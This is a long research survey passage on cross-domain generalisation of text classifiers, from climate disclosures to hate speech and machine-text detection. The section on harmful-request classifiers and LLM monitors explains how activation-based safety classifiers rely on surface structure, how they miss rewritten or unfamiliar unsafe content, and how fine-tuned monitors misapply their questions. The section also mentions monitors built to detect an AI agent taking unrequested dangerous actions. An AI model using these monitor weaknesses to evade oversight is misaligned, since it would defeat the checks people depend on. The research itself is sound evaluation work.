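For Strategy, the short description mentions the effects of climate risks and opportunities on a company's business and financial planning. The recommended disclosures add narrower topics, such as how well the strategy would hold up in different climate scenarios. The criteria are brief items such as "Impact on financial planning".

The extra detail can lead a model to focus on single words. One report passage, whose label is Strategy, describes an $8.4 million government fund for carbon farming. Qwen3-32B classified it correctly with the short descriptions but switched to Metrics & Targets when the prompt contained more detail, perhaps because the passage mentions carbon so often. But the detail helped with a sample disclosure about testing a portfolio's "resilience" against energy scenarios. Qwen3-32B first chose Risk Management, then correctly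 chose Strategy once the prompt mentioned resilience and scenarios. Li and colleagues picked these two examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common either effect is. On the sample disclosures, the longest prompt gave seven of the eleven models their best score, and the average fell slightly only because the other four lost more than those seven gained.

Li and colleagues conclude that definitions transfer well because they describe the labels rather than one source. But the official definitions did not come from the reports, so they did not have to transfer. The TCFD wrote the definitions and also listed the sample disclosures, which may be why the definitions fit the disclosures so well.

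In a further experiment that supports this reading, Li and colleagues wrote new definitions based on 80 labelled report passages, with the same number of words as the version with recommended disclosures. Averaged over four models, the new definitions raised the score on reports from 56.3 to 63.8 but lowered it on sample disclosures from 66.3 to 63.8. Definitions can therefore be as closely tied to their source as a set of examples.

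Detail also helps more when the classes depend on fine distinctions. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) asked four open LLMs to classify what one political actor did to another in a news report. Under the coding rules, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, holding one as a protest and ending one as yielding. Macro-F1 over 15 categories was 45.7 with label names, 57.4 with short definitions and 63.3 after the researchers added examples and rules for easily confused categories. On a second dataset, which had only two classes, cooperation and conflict, the full guidance raised the score by 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the same two classes on the main dataset. However, the models applied the guidance inconsistently. Reversing the order of the definitions changed 21.2% of the predictions on a subset of the data, although accuracy stayed about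 the same.

Definitions are less effective when a new source uses a familiar label in an unfamiliar sense. Mishra and colleagues tested this by attaching each definition to a different label. On three political datasets, Mistral-7B's answers matched the new definition in only 3% to 13% of cases and the label's original meaning in 21% to 56%. Definitions do affect LLMs' performance, which *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reports was significantly lower when definitions were swapped or corrupted, but the examples need to agree with them. When Mishra and colleagues also relabelled the examples to match the new definitions, Mistral-7B's F1 score under those definitions rose from about 0.02 to between 0.49 and 0.70.

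### Why similar examples stop helping

Choosing similar examples assumes that texts with similar wording usually have the same label. Li and colleagues found that the search by meaning left out the correct class for 10.4% of report passages and 11.2% of sample disclosures. This small difference probably doesn't explain the failure on sample disclosures.

They then prompted two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with exactly two examples per class and varied how similar the examples were to the test text. The table shows the effect on accuracy in points, averaged over both models and both similarity measures.

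| Change to the examples | Report passages | Sample disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Similar examples of the correct class | +16.7 | +9.5 |
| Similar examples of the other classes | −9.2 | −10.2 |
| Similar examples of all classes | +7.6 | −0.7 |

A similar example from the correct class helped much less when it came from the other source, while similar examples from the wrong classes still did about as much harm. On the sample disclosures, the help and harm cancelled out. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the experiment used only 56 test texts from each source, but correct-class examples did help significantly less (95% interval for the drop from 1.9 to 12.8 points). Every prompt had two examples per class, so the gain on reports cannot come from choosing the most common label among the examples.

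The evidence that random examples are better than similar ones on a new source is weaker. In the main experiment, random examples beat similar-word examples by 1.8 points on average and did better for nine of the eleven models. But the random method used one fixed set of eight examples, so a lucky draw could have helped many models at once.

Long, Wang and Pan (2023), in *Adapt in Contexts*, found the same pattern with ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5). They classified Amazon reviews as positive, neutral or negative using examples from another product category. Over six pairs of categories, ChatGPT's average accuracy was 71.6% without examples, 72.9% with random ones and 72.2% with the most similar ones. Random examples did better than similar ones on every pair, though by only 0.03 points from electronics to books. The weaker LLaMA-Alpaca did better with similar examples (64.1%) than with random ones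 (55.9%) or none (61.5%). Long and colleagues suggest that varied examples help an LLM understand the task, but they did not test this explanation.

A theoretical account comes from Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*. Suppose there are two classes, and let η_S(x) and η_T(x) be the probabilities that text x is positive according to the labels of the old and the new source. Call x reliable if

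(η_S(x) − ½) / (η_T(x) − ½) ≥ κ

for some positive number κ. Both sources then favour the same label, and the old source does so at least κ times as strongly. Let δ be the share of texts in the new source that are not reliable, and suppose that no kind of text is more than λ times as common in the new source as in the old one. If E is a classifier's excess error over the lowest possible error rate on a source, Zhu and colleagues prove that

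E_T ≤ δ + (λ / κ) × E_S

The proof adds up the accuracy lost through each wrong choice, which is |2η(x) − 1|. For reliable texts, this loss is at most 1/κ times as large on the new source as on the old one, and the texts are at most λ times as common. Together, these bounds give the second term. The loss is at most 1 for each remaining text, so those texts add at most δ.

A larger collection of labelled texts can reduce the second term but not the first. In the worst case, no method that uses only the old source's labels can bring the excess error below δ/2. The theory also explains why retrieval often works within one source. Only a few of 16 random examples may resemble the test text, but a search through a large collection can find 16 that do.

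The theory does not predict all of the climate results. It treats an LLM as a majority vote among its examples, and it compares similar examples from the old source with random examples from the new source, but not with random examples from the old source. It suggests two reasons why retrieval might have failed. The labels may be applied differently in the two collections, which would make δ large, or few report passages may read like sample disclosures, which would make λ large.

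Zhu and colleagues isolated the first cause in a sentiment experiment where Qwen3.5-4B had to predict how one particular annotator would label sentences that annotators often disagreed on. Among examples labelled by that annotator, similar ones worked much better than random ones. After the researchers added labels from 100 other annotators to the collection, similar examples still had an advantage in prompts with up to 16 examples. As the share of other people's labels grew further, performance declined, and random examples from the right annotator eventually worked better. The larger Qwen3.5-27B had the same problem.

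Jiang and colleagues choose examples using the distribution of labels as well as similarity, and report that their method also works when the examples come from another domain.

### Fine-tuning on one source

Li and colleagues trained their LoRA models with prompts that contained only the label names, and repeated the training with three random seeds. They tested the models with either the same prompts or prompts with short definitions. To make all the methods comparable, the next table averages their published scores over the same four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-32B.

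| Method | Report passages | Sample disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Short definitions | 57.7 | 63.6 |
| Definitions with recommended disclosures | 56.3 | 66.3 |
| Definitions based on report passages | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| Eight random examples | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Examples with similar words | 66.8 | 64.6 |
| LoRA, label names only | 71.3 | 65.9 |
| LoRA, short definitions | 71.8 | 67.3 |

On reports, LoRA with short definitions scored 15.5 points higher than the prompt with recommended disclosures. On sample disclosures, it scored only 1 point higher, a small gain for training on 1,000 labelled texts. For Qwen3-8B, the prompt with recommended disclosures scored 68.3 on the sample disclosures, compared with 66.2 for fine-tuning. Adding short definitions to the prompts of the four fine-tuned models raised each model's score on the sample disclosures by 0.4 to 2.4 points, without further training.

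The study also includes ClimateBERT, a smaller BERT-type model for climate texts, fine-tuned on the same reports. It scored 71.0 on report passages, higher than any of the eleven LLMs without examples or fine-tuning, the best of which reached 65.7. On the sample disclosures, which were a new source for it, ClimateBERT scored 64.8. Eight of the eleven LLMs scored higher than that when their prompts included the recommended disclosures as definitions, with GPT-5-mini highest at 70.3. The close match between these definitions and the sample disclosures favoured the LLMs.

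Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to keep using a label's original meaning after the label is redefined. When Mishra and colleagues repeated their test with reassigned definitions after LoRA training, the two models they used kept to the original meaning more often on all three datasets, by 4.6 to 29.4 points. Training a model on coding instructions does not necessarily solve this. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B, trained to follow one or more political codebooks, performed poorly on codebooks it had not seen. The paper attributes this to overfitting but suggests that training on many more codebooks might help.

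### Target drops from the reversed experiment

Li and colleagues also measured a target drop by adapting models on the sample disclosures and testing them on both collections. The table gives macro-F1 scores, averaged over four models for similar examples and over two models for LoRA, again with short definitions.

| Test texts and method | Adapted on the same source | Adapted on the other source | Target drop |
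|---|---|---|---|
| **Report passages** | | | |
| Examples with similar words | 63.85 | 58.72 | 5.13 |
| Examples with similar meaning | 65.07 | 58.04 | 7.03 |
| LoRA | 71.70 | 61.52 | 10.18 |
| **Sample disclosures** | | | |
| Examples with similar words | 76.69 | 70.59 | 6.10 |
| Examples with similar meaning | 74.90 | 73.17 | 1.73 |
| LoRA | 74.90 | 69.86 | 5.04 |

Adapting on the same source as the test documents was better in all six comparisons. LoRA models trained on reports had a source drop of less than 2 points (from 71.70 to 69.86) but a target drop of 5 points.

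The size of each drop is less certain. For adaptation, 800 report passages were available but only 351 sample disclosures, which probably makes the drops on report passages too large and those on sample disclosures too small. The test set of sample disclosures also shrank to 123 texts, or 116 for LoRA, so a difference of 1.73 points there could come from about two texts. This experiment did not include random examples, so their target drop is unknown.

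All of these results come from one pair of collections, the only public pair with the same four labels that Li and colleagues knew of. The style, the content and the annotators' rules all differ between the two collections, so the study cannot separate their effects. On the new source, most of the averages lie within a few points of each other, so a different pair could easily change which method ranks first there.

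### Fine-tuning and prompting in other comparisons

The climate study used 1,000 texts for fine-tuning and at most eight examples in a prompt. That is a realistic choice for a developer, but it gives fine-tuning far more data. Mosbach and colleagues compared the two methods using the same number of examples. They tested OPT models on natural language inference, with sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. With 16 examples for each method, fine-tuning OPT-13B gave scores 8 or 11 points higher than in-context examples, depending on the training dataset. With the 30-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning scored the same on one dataset and 2 points lower on the other. The models are old, and the test sets are artificial rather than drawn from new document sources.

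Fine-tuning results also depended on when training stopped. Many of the smaller models did well on the difficult pairs only when Mosbach and colleagues used those pairs to choose among versions saved during training. For OPT-13B, 50 randomly chosen test examples were enough to tell which versions generalised well. A developer who can label only 50 texts from a new source might therefore do better to use them to choose a model than to train on them.

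Unlabelled texts from the new source can also help. Long and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on reviews from one product category, placing similar unlabelled reviews from the target category before each training text. The model learned to predict both the words of these reviews and the label of the training text. Average accuracy on the target categories was 74.1%, compared with 72.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 72.9% for ChatGPT's best average. When random target reviews replaced the similar ones, average accuracy was only 62.4%. Long and colleagues suspect that the random reviews often expressed the opposite sentiment.

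In medicine, fine-tuned LLMs have kept much of their accuracy at other institutions, though few studies make the full comparison. In *MedSlice*, Davis, Sounack and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to find sections of clinical notes, such as the patient's history. Its F1 score was 0.92 on their own notes and 0.85 on an external test set, a source drop that may just mean the external notes were harder. *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (2024) compared fine-tuned LLaMA models with fine-tuned BERT at finding medical terms and the relations between them. The LLaMA models did significantly better, including on data from an institution that wasn't in the training set.

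Training on material that is not specific to one institution may transfer especially well. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) describes eight LLMs fine-tuned to assign German diagnosis codes, using data based on the official code catalogue. Fine-tuning improved all eight on diagnoses from another institution, and the gain was larger than on the main test set. The external set was small and covered a narrow clinical field, so the larger gain may not be typical. But the result is similar to that for official definitions in the climate study, where the guidance also came from outside the old source.

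Other studies compare the methods without changing the source. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) found that LLMs given examples came close to fine-tuned transformers on 15 sets of medical articles, but the examples came from the same set as the test articles. In law, *LAMUS* reports that Llama-3-8B reached 85.3% accuracy after fine-tuning, far above its score before. Generic legal examples made Llama-3-8B less accurate but had little effect on SaulLM-54B, a much larger model. Neither study shows how well a fine-tuned classifier would perform on documents from another source.

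## Hate speech and other harmful content across datasets

The two climate collections shared the same four labels, but hate speech datasets often define hate speech differently. A classifier can therefore apply the definition it learned without error and still score badly on a new dataset.

### One post, two correct labels

*Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) collects sentences from the Stormfront forum. Its criteria for hate speech include a deliberate attack on a specific group of people. SBIC, a collection of posts from Reddit and Twitter, records whether crowd workers found each post offensive. To get two classes, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, follow earlier work and count a post as hate if its combined offensiveness score is at least 0.5. A post that calls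 a football referee a blind idiot is offensive but attacks no group, so it would probably count as hate under the SBIC rule but not under the Stormfront rule.

Suppose a new source has 1,000 posts, of which 300 attack a group, 200 only insult an individual and 500 do neither. A classifier that follows the Stormfront rule perfectly will flag only the 300 attacks on groups. If the test labels follow the SBIC rule, the 200 insults count as hateful posts that it missed. Its F1 score is 0.75 for hate and 0.83 for the other class, so its macro-F1 is 79 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is 21 points lower than if the labels followed the Stormfront rule.

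Such differences are common. *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists 47 different labels from 69 datasets. Researchers who combine datasets usually have to reduce these labels to two classes. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), for example, combines sixteen datasets and, in three of them, counts posts labelled "offensive" as hate. The paper describes this as a simplification that readers should keep in mind when comparing results across datasets.

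Annotators can disagree even when they share a definition. The Stormfront annotators found both of their criteria hard to apply. Annotators for some datasets receive only a definition, while those for the Davidson collection of tweets were also told to imagine the context in which a tweet might appear, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021). In another widely used dataset, some identical retweets have different labels, according to studies cited in *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022).

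Researchers also resolve disagreements between annotators in different ways. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) found that 48 datasets use a simple majority vote and nine discard the disputed posts. Discarding these posts probably makes a test set easier, so a classifier trained on such a dataset may lose accuracy for that reason alone when it is tested on one that uses a majority vote.

### A loss split into dataset and language

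Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to measure how much of the loss of accuracy comes from changing the dataset and how much from changing the language. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT on OLID, a collection of English posts labelled offensive or not, and tested it on MLMA, which has posts in English, French and Arabic. The English part of MLMA changes the dataset but not the language, so they attribute the whole drop there to the dataset. They attribute any further drop in French or Arabic to the language.

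Macro-F1 fell 36.4 points when the dataset changed, from 79.5 on OLID to 43.1 on English MLMA. Changing the language lowered it by another 6.5 points for French and 17.7 for Arabic. Ren and colleagues conclude that differences between the datasets, especially in annotation standards, matter much more than language.

This conclusion is shaky because MLMA's classes are very uneven. The researchers counted a post as non-offensive only if "normal" was its sole label, which left 11.8% of English posts in that class. The table compares the model's macro-F1 with that of a program that always answers "offensive". The last column shows results for a model that Ren and colleagues trained further on half of MLMA, mixed with some OLID posts. They tested all the models on the other half of MLMA.

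| MLMA test set | Offensive posts | Always "offensive" | Trained on OLID only | Also trained on MLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.2% | 46.9 | 43.1 | 53.8 |
| French | 79.6% | 44.3 | 36.6 | 63.7 |
| Arabic | 72.7% | 42.1 | 25.4 | 67.9 |

In all three languages, the OLID model did worse than a program that always gives the same answer. Its Arabic score was close to the 21.4 that a program would get by never answering "offensive", so the model probably recognised very little offensive Arabic.

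The 36.4 points are also a source drop, so they include any difference in difficulty between OLID and MLMA. The target drop, estimated roughly from the last column, is 10.7 points for English, 27.1 for French and 42.5 for Arabic. Most of the English loss therefore remained even after training on MLMA. If the English figure again represents the dataset effect, language accounts for the other 16.4 points for French and 31.8 for Arabic, which is more than the dataset does. These estimates are imprecise because they come from single training runs of a model that saw all three languages, but the ranking of the two causes does depend on which drop the researcher measures.

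Adapting a model to the new dataset can also lower its score on the old one. After further training on 500 English MLMA posts alone, the model's score on OLID fell to 37.1, 68.6 and 24.8 in three runs. Mixing OLID posts into larger training sets limited the loss to about 3 or 4 points. Conflicting labelling rules could cause the drop, but a model trained on posts that are 88% offensive may also learn to label too many posts offensive.

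### Embeddings on four implicit-hate datasets

Cheremetiev and colleagues studied implicit hate, which uses stereotypes, sarcasm or coded language instead of slurs. They used LLM-based embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. They added a small classifier to each model and fine-tuned both on the Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC), a collection of tweets from US extremist accounts. They left out its explicitly hateful tweets, so the hateful class contained only implicit hate.

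The other three datasets use different rules. SBIC uses the offensiveness score, and ToxiGen, which is machine-written, uses a combined toxicity rating. People wrote the DynaHate examples to fool a classifier. The table gives macro-F1 on IHC and the target drop, in points, when the IHC classifier was tested on each of the other datasets.

| Embedding model | Parameters | Score on IHC | Drop on SBIC | Drop on DynaHate | Drop on ToxiGen |
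|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.56 billion | 79.6 | – | 27.2 | 11.2 |
| Stella | 1.5 billion | 79.7 | 14.2 | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| Jasper | 2 billion | 81.7 | 13.2 | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| NV-Embed | 7 billion | 81.2 | 10.1 | 17.8 | 1.9 |

The table omits E5's drop on SBIC because the published score is identical to Stella's and is probably a copying error. The drops on SBIC and DynaHate may be somewhat too large, because both datasets have more than twice as many labelled posts as IHC.

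The four models scored within about 2 points of each other on IHC, but the largest model's score fell much less on new datasets. The contrast with older classifiers was even greater. The best earlier RoBERTa-based method nearly matched NV-Embed on IHC, with a score of 80.6, but scored 64.5 on ToxiGen, compared with NV-Embed's 84.8.

Size cannot be the only reason. Llama 3 8B, a general LLM fine-tuned in the same way, scored 78.4 on IHC and 63.4 on ToxiGen, and Qwen3-8B scored 77.0 and 71.4. The embedding models had extra training that moves the vectors of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart, which may help. They may also have been trained on the test data, but Cheremetiev and colleagues found no mention of these datasets in the descriptions of the embedding models' training data.

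The drop also depends on which dataset the classifier is trained on. In a version that left NV-Embed's weights unchanged and trained only the added classifier, the target drop was 12.9 points from IHC to SBIC and 16.2 points from SBIC to IHC. One possible reason is that a classifier trained on SBIC learns to detect offensive posts, and so flags rude tweets that IHC labels harmless. But 54% of SBIC posts count as hate, compared with 29% in IHC, and that difference could also explain the larger drop.

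Some of the classifiers' apparent errors are annotation mistakes. Cheremetiev and colleagues read the tweets that their classifiers got wrong with high confidence and found some obviously hateful ones labelled "not hate".

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A developer could instead train one model on many datasets, with a separate question for each labelling scheme. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) did this with 36 English datasets and about 650,000 examples. They kept the original labels and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to answer questions such as whether a text is hateful or which group it targets. To test the model on unfamiliar datasets, they trained nine more versions, each leaving out one of the nine test datasets.

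The test covers 17 tasks. Fifteen are classification tasks, and the other two involve finding or rewriting toxic passages. The table shows some of the classification tasks and their average. Most scores are macro-F1.

| Task | No fine-tuning | Trained on the other datasets | Trained on all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogynous or not (AMI18) | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| Sexist or not (EDOS) | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 |
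| Offensive or not (OffensEval) | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| Hateful or not (HatEval) | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| Targeted or not (OffensEval) | 72.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| Targeted or not (HASOC) | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.8 |
| Average of 15 classification tasks | 52.4 | 58.0 | 71.0 |

Training on the other datasets added 5.6 points on average, and including the test dataset's own training data added another 13.0, which is a target drop. The other datasets helped a lot when they were labeled for a similar question, as with misogyny. But on five of the 15 tasks, three of which involve deciding whether a text is targeted, the model did worse than without fine-tuning.

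In HatEval, a message is targeted only if it is aimed at an individual, while HASOC also includes messages aimed at groups. An insult to all immigrants is therefore targeted in HASOC but not in HatEval. About half of the HatEval training examples are targeted, compared with 85% in HASOC and 88% in OffensEval. The model's average HatEval score for this question and one other was 29.3 after training on the other datasets and 80.0 once the training data included HatEval. The model could not have learned HatEval's narrower definition from the other datasets, and the prompt did not state it.

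Edman and colleagues left definitions out because many datasets do not provide them. They also worry that a model might use a fixed definition to recognise the dataset instead of reading what the definition says, so they suggest rewording the definitions during training. Written definitions helped with climate disclosures and could be more useful here, where the same word has several meanings.

Edman and colleagues could not find a few-shot prompt that matched their zero-shot one, but they publish no few-shot scores. GPT-5-mini, prompted without fine-tuning, averaged 58.6 on the 15 tasks. A much newer or larger model might therefore match the benefit of training on other datasets, though not the 71.0 reached when the training data includes the dataset being tested.

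They also argue that BERT-type classifiers cannot generalise in this way. A BERT model with a fixed set of output classes cannot answer a new kind of question. But for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is hateful, it could also have learned from the other datasets, and they did not test this.

### Ten questions instead of one

In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) separate what a text contains from how a dataset labels it. They compared definitions of hate speech from international organisations and social media platforms and turned the recurring elements into ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text targets a protected group, contains a slur or calls for discrimination, and whether the writer endorses the hateful message or only quotes it.

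An LLM answers each question without seeing its other answers. In each prompt, Girón and colleagues explain the question and give a few examples, but they never ask whether the text is hate speech. A decision tree, which is a sequence of simple tests such as "if the text targets a protected group and contains a slur, label it hate", then combines the ten answers. Girón and colleagues learn these tests from a dataset's labels. To adopt a new labelling rule, a developer can keep the LLM's answers and retrain only the tree, which takes very little computation.

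Without any training data from the test dataset, the checklist did better than asking the LLM directly whether a text is hate speech in 37 of 40 comparisons, across eight LLMs and five datasets. On HateXplain, for example, it raised Mistral 7B's AUROC from 62.1% to 79.7%. But the checklist had other advantages besides its separate questions, including examples in the prompts and a decision tree trained on labelled posts from other datasets, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

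The comparison with fine-tuning is less favourable. Girón and colleagues trained both methods on one dataset and tested them on four others. The table gives AUROC in percent for two of the eight LLMs, with the average over the four new datasets.

| Training dataset and LLM | Checklist, same dataset | Checklist, new datasets | Fine-tuned, same dataset | Fine-tuned, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
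| **Measuring Hate Speech** | | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 89.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.6 | 87.0 | 91.3 | 88.9 |
| **HateXplain** | | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 82.6 | 88.5 | 92.5 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.7 | 88.3 | 91.5 | 86.4 |
| **Stormfront** | | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 88.8 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90.0 | 84.6 | 95.0 | 86.2 |

Across the eight LLMs and three training datasets, fine-tuning had a higher average score than the checklist on new datasets in 16 of 24 cases. Girón and colleagues nevertheless describe the checklist as more robust, mainly because they divide each new score by the score on the training dataset. A low starting score raises this ratio. After training on Measuring Hate Speech, the checklist with Llama 3 8B scored 78.0% on that dataset and averaged 81.6% on the new ones, a ratio of 105%. The fine-tuned model scored higher on all five datasets,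 with 91.1% on the training dataset and an average of 88.7% on the new ones, but its ratio was only 97%.

The checklist helps most when fine-tuning goes badly. Mistral 24B, fine-tuned on HateXplain, fell from 92.4% to an average of 65.8% on new datasets, while its checklist version averaged 90.1%. Checklist results also depended less on which dataset supplied the labels, at least for most of the larger LLMs.

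Fine-tuned LLMs generally transferred much better than BERT-type models. After training on Measuring Hate Speech, BERT had an AUROC of 86.9% on that dataset and an average of 74.2% on others, while Mistral 7B lost less than 2 points. Because they use AUROC, these comparisons don't count errors that arise when one dataset labels milder content as hate than another does.

### Classifiers of harmful requests

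Companies also use classifiers to recognise requests that an AI system should refuse. In one inexpensive design, developers train a small classifier on an LLM's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, and leave the LLM unchanged. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this design in *False Sense of Security* with seven LLMs from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained each classifier on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful requests from one of two other datasets.

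Wang and colleagues report accuracy above 98% on held-out texts from the training datasets, and drops of 15 to 99 percentage points on three new datasets. Their detailed results include some smaller drops, with accuracy falling by 4 to 21 points on new harmless texts and by 56 to 99 points on new harmful ones. With Gemma 3 27B, one classifier recognised none of the requests in a harmful test set as harmful.

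Each new test set contains only one class, which makes these figures look worse than a mixed test might. A classifier that labels nearly everything harmless has close to 0% accuracy on a harmful set and close to 100% on a harmless one. It might still give harmful requests higher scores than harmless ones, in which case a different threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy. AUROC on a mixture of new harmful and harmless texts would have measured how often the harmful texts receive higher scores.

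Further experiments give better evidence that the classifiers rely on shortcuts. GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests to ask for something harmless while keeping their sentence structure. The classifiers correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests in a different structure, the share rose to 83% to 100% in the two datasets tested. A simple classifier based on word counts also scored 84% to 100% on the original datasets, so high scores there do not require an understanding of harm.

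When asked directly, three of the LLMs, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, did much better than the activation classifiers. Each correctly classified between 96.5% and 100% of the texts on each of four datasets, including all three on which the activation classifiers had done poorly. The LLMs therefore had the information needed to recognise harm, but the small classifiers had not learned to use it. Wang and colleagues do not report how the LLMs did on the rewritten requests, which would have been a harder test.

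Full fine-tuning does not remove the problem either. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Gemma 2 9B safety classifier. It caught 90.8% of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, but an average of only 31.3% across seven kinds missing from its training data. More varied training data improved detection of only some of those seven kinds.

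### When the model keeps the old question

An LLM given its classification rule in the prompt could in principle switch to a new rule without further training. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested how fine-tuning on one rule affects this ability. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 8 to 235 billion parameters with LoRA to answer a single question about each text.

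Some of the benefit of training carried over to other tasks. In one experiment, Martin and Roger trained models to recognise users who wanted help with computer crime, then tested them on detecting whether an AI agent had done something dangerous that nobody had requested. The models achieved 75% of the improvement from training directly on the second task. Training on less similar tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews, helped less. Extra examples about computer crime were still useful when they outnumbered examples of the target task by 14 to 1.

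Performance stayed the same when Martin and Roger reworded the question or asked for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0. Training on these one-word answers also improved Qwen3-8B's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94 when the model reasoned before answering.

But the models sometimes ignored a change in the question itself. After training on computer crime, a model also flagged other kinds of harm, such as misinformation, although the prompt asked only about computer crime. Martin and Roger call this "overflowing". They call a second failure "sticking". When they showed a model the kinds of conversation it was trained on and asked whether the user was French, it tended to answer "yes" for harmful requests, although it had answered correctly before the training.

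Putting a new dataset's definition of hate speech in the prompt may not be enough to make a model apply it if fine-tuning has already taught the model another rule for similar posts. Mishra and colleagues found a similar result with political texts, where fine-tuned models kept applying a label's original meaning after its definition changed.

Martin and Roger largely corrected both failures by training the models afterwards on general instructions, though the models then did slightly worse on the original classification task. Each classification example contributes only one word to the training, whereas an ordinary answer contributes thousands, so when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data, the long answers outweighed the classification examples. Training on 3,000 classification examples first, and then on 200,000 general ones, preserved most of the benefit of the classification training.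 The experiments used only one family of models and a few tasks, so it is unclear how often other LLMs would keep applying an old rule.

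## Detecting machine-written text across domains and generators

Detectors of machine-written text suffer less from conflicting labels than hate speech classifiers do, because whether a person or a language model wrote a text is usually a matter of fact, while what counts as hateful depends partly on a dataset's definition. Their problem is that both the domain (here, the subject or setting of the texts) and the generator (the model that wrote the machine texts) can change between training and use.

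### Two separate shifts

A new generator changes only the machine-written texts. If the human texts and the threshold stay the same, the detector mislabels as many human texts as before, though it may miss more machine-written ones. A new domain changes the human texts as well, so the detector may also mislabel more of them. Developers can collect human texts from their own domain in advance, but not the output of models that do not exist yet.

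El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, measured the effects of unfamiliar domains and unfamiliar generators separately. Their data cover ten domains, such as news, stories and scientific writing, and 30 LLMs from seven families. They used a linear classifier with 284 linguistic features, including word classes, readability and emotional vocabulary. Average macro-F1 was 74.1 when the classifier was trained on the family it was tested on and 62.4 when it was trained on the other six, a target drop of 11.7 points. When the test domain was left out of training instead, macro-F1 fell from 90.3 to 80.0, a target drop of 10.3 points.

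Results varied widely around these averages. The drop was 35 points for the EleutherAI models, but classifiers tested on text from OpenAI's models scored 5.5 points higher when trained on the other families than when trained on OpenAI texts alone. The classifiers trained on other families or domains also had more training data, so both average drops are probably too small.

Lexical richness, the variety of a text's vocabulary, was the most dependable signal. El Attar and colleagues tested it on four new domains, with machine texts by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol. A classifier using only the three measures of lexical richness scored 89.4, compared with 81.1 for one using all 284 features. Most of the other features were apparently tied to the training domains or generators.

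### Asymmetric transfer

A detector can transfer much better from one benchmark to another than in the reverse direction. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on each of two benchmarks, using 30 linguistic features. PAN contains essays, news and fiction, while COLING covers more than a dozen domains and more generators than PAN. The table gives F1 scores for the machine-written class. XGBoost and random forest both combine many decision trees.

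| Classifier | Trained on PAN, tested on PAN | Trained on PAN, tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |

XGBoost trained on PAN scored almost 30 points lower on COLING than on PAN, whereas the classifiers trained on COLING did about as well on PAN as on COLING, or better. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that this may be because COLING's more varied training texts produce more robust classifiers, or because COLING is harder.

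The target drops support the second explanation. On COLING, classifiers trained on PAN scored 4 points lower on average than those trained on COLING, and logistic regression scored 1 point higher. The classifiers trained on COLING had seemed to transfer well, but on PAN they scored 13 to 19 points lower than those trained on PAN.

The stable scores of the COLING-trained classifiers may not reflect much ability to detect machine text. About 63% of the COLING test texts and 64% of the PAN ones are machine-written, so a program that labelled every text "machine" would get an F1 of about 77 on COLING and 78 on PAN. Most of the COLING-trained classifiers scored within 3 points of those scores on both benchmarks. The random forest, which scored best on COLING, wrongly labelled 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts in that test set (74%) as machine-written.

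XGBoost's large drop may also have a technical cause. The most important feature in the PAN model was the diversity of word classes, which Pudasaini and colleagues define as an entropy. Its published averages are about 2.3 for PAN and 12.0 for COLING, but entropy over even 50 word classes cannot exceed 5.6 bits. The researchers seem to have calculated the feature differently for the two benchmarks, which could mislead a classifier even if the writing were identical. The COLING model instead relied most on the number of paragraphs. The machine texts it classified correctly had a median of one paragraph, while the human texts had 17. Another corpus may not have this difference in formatting.

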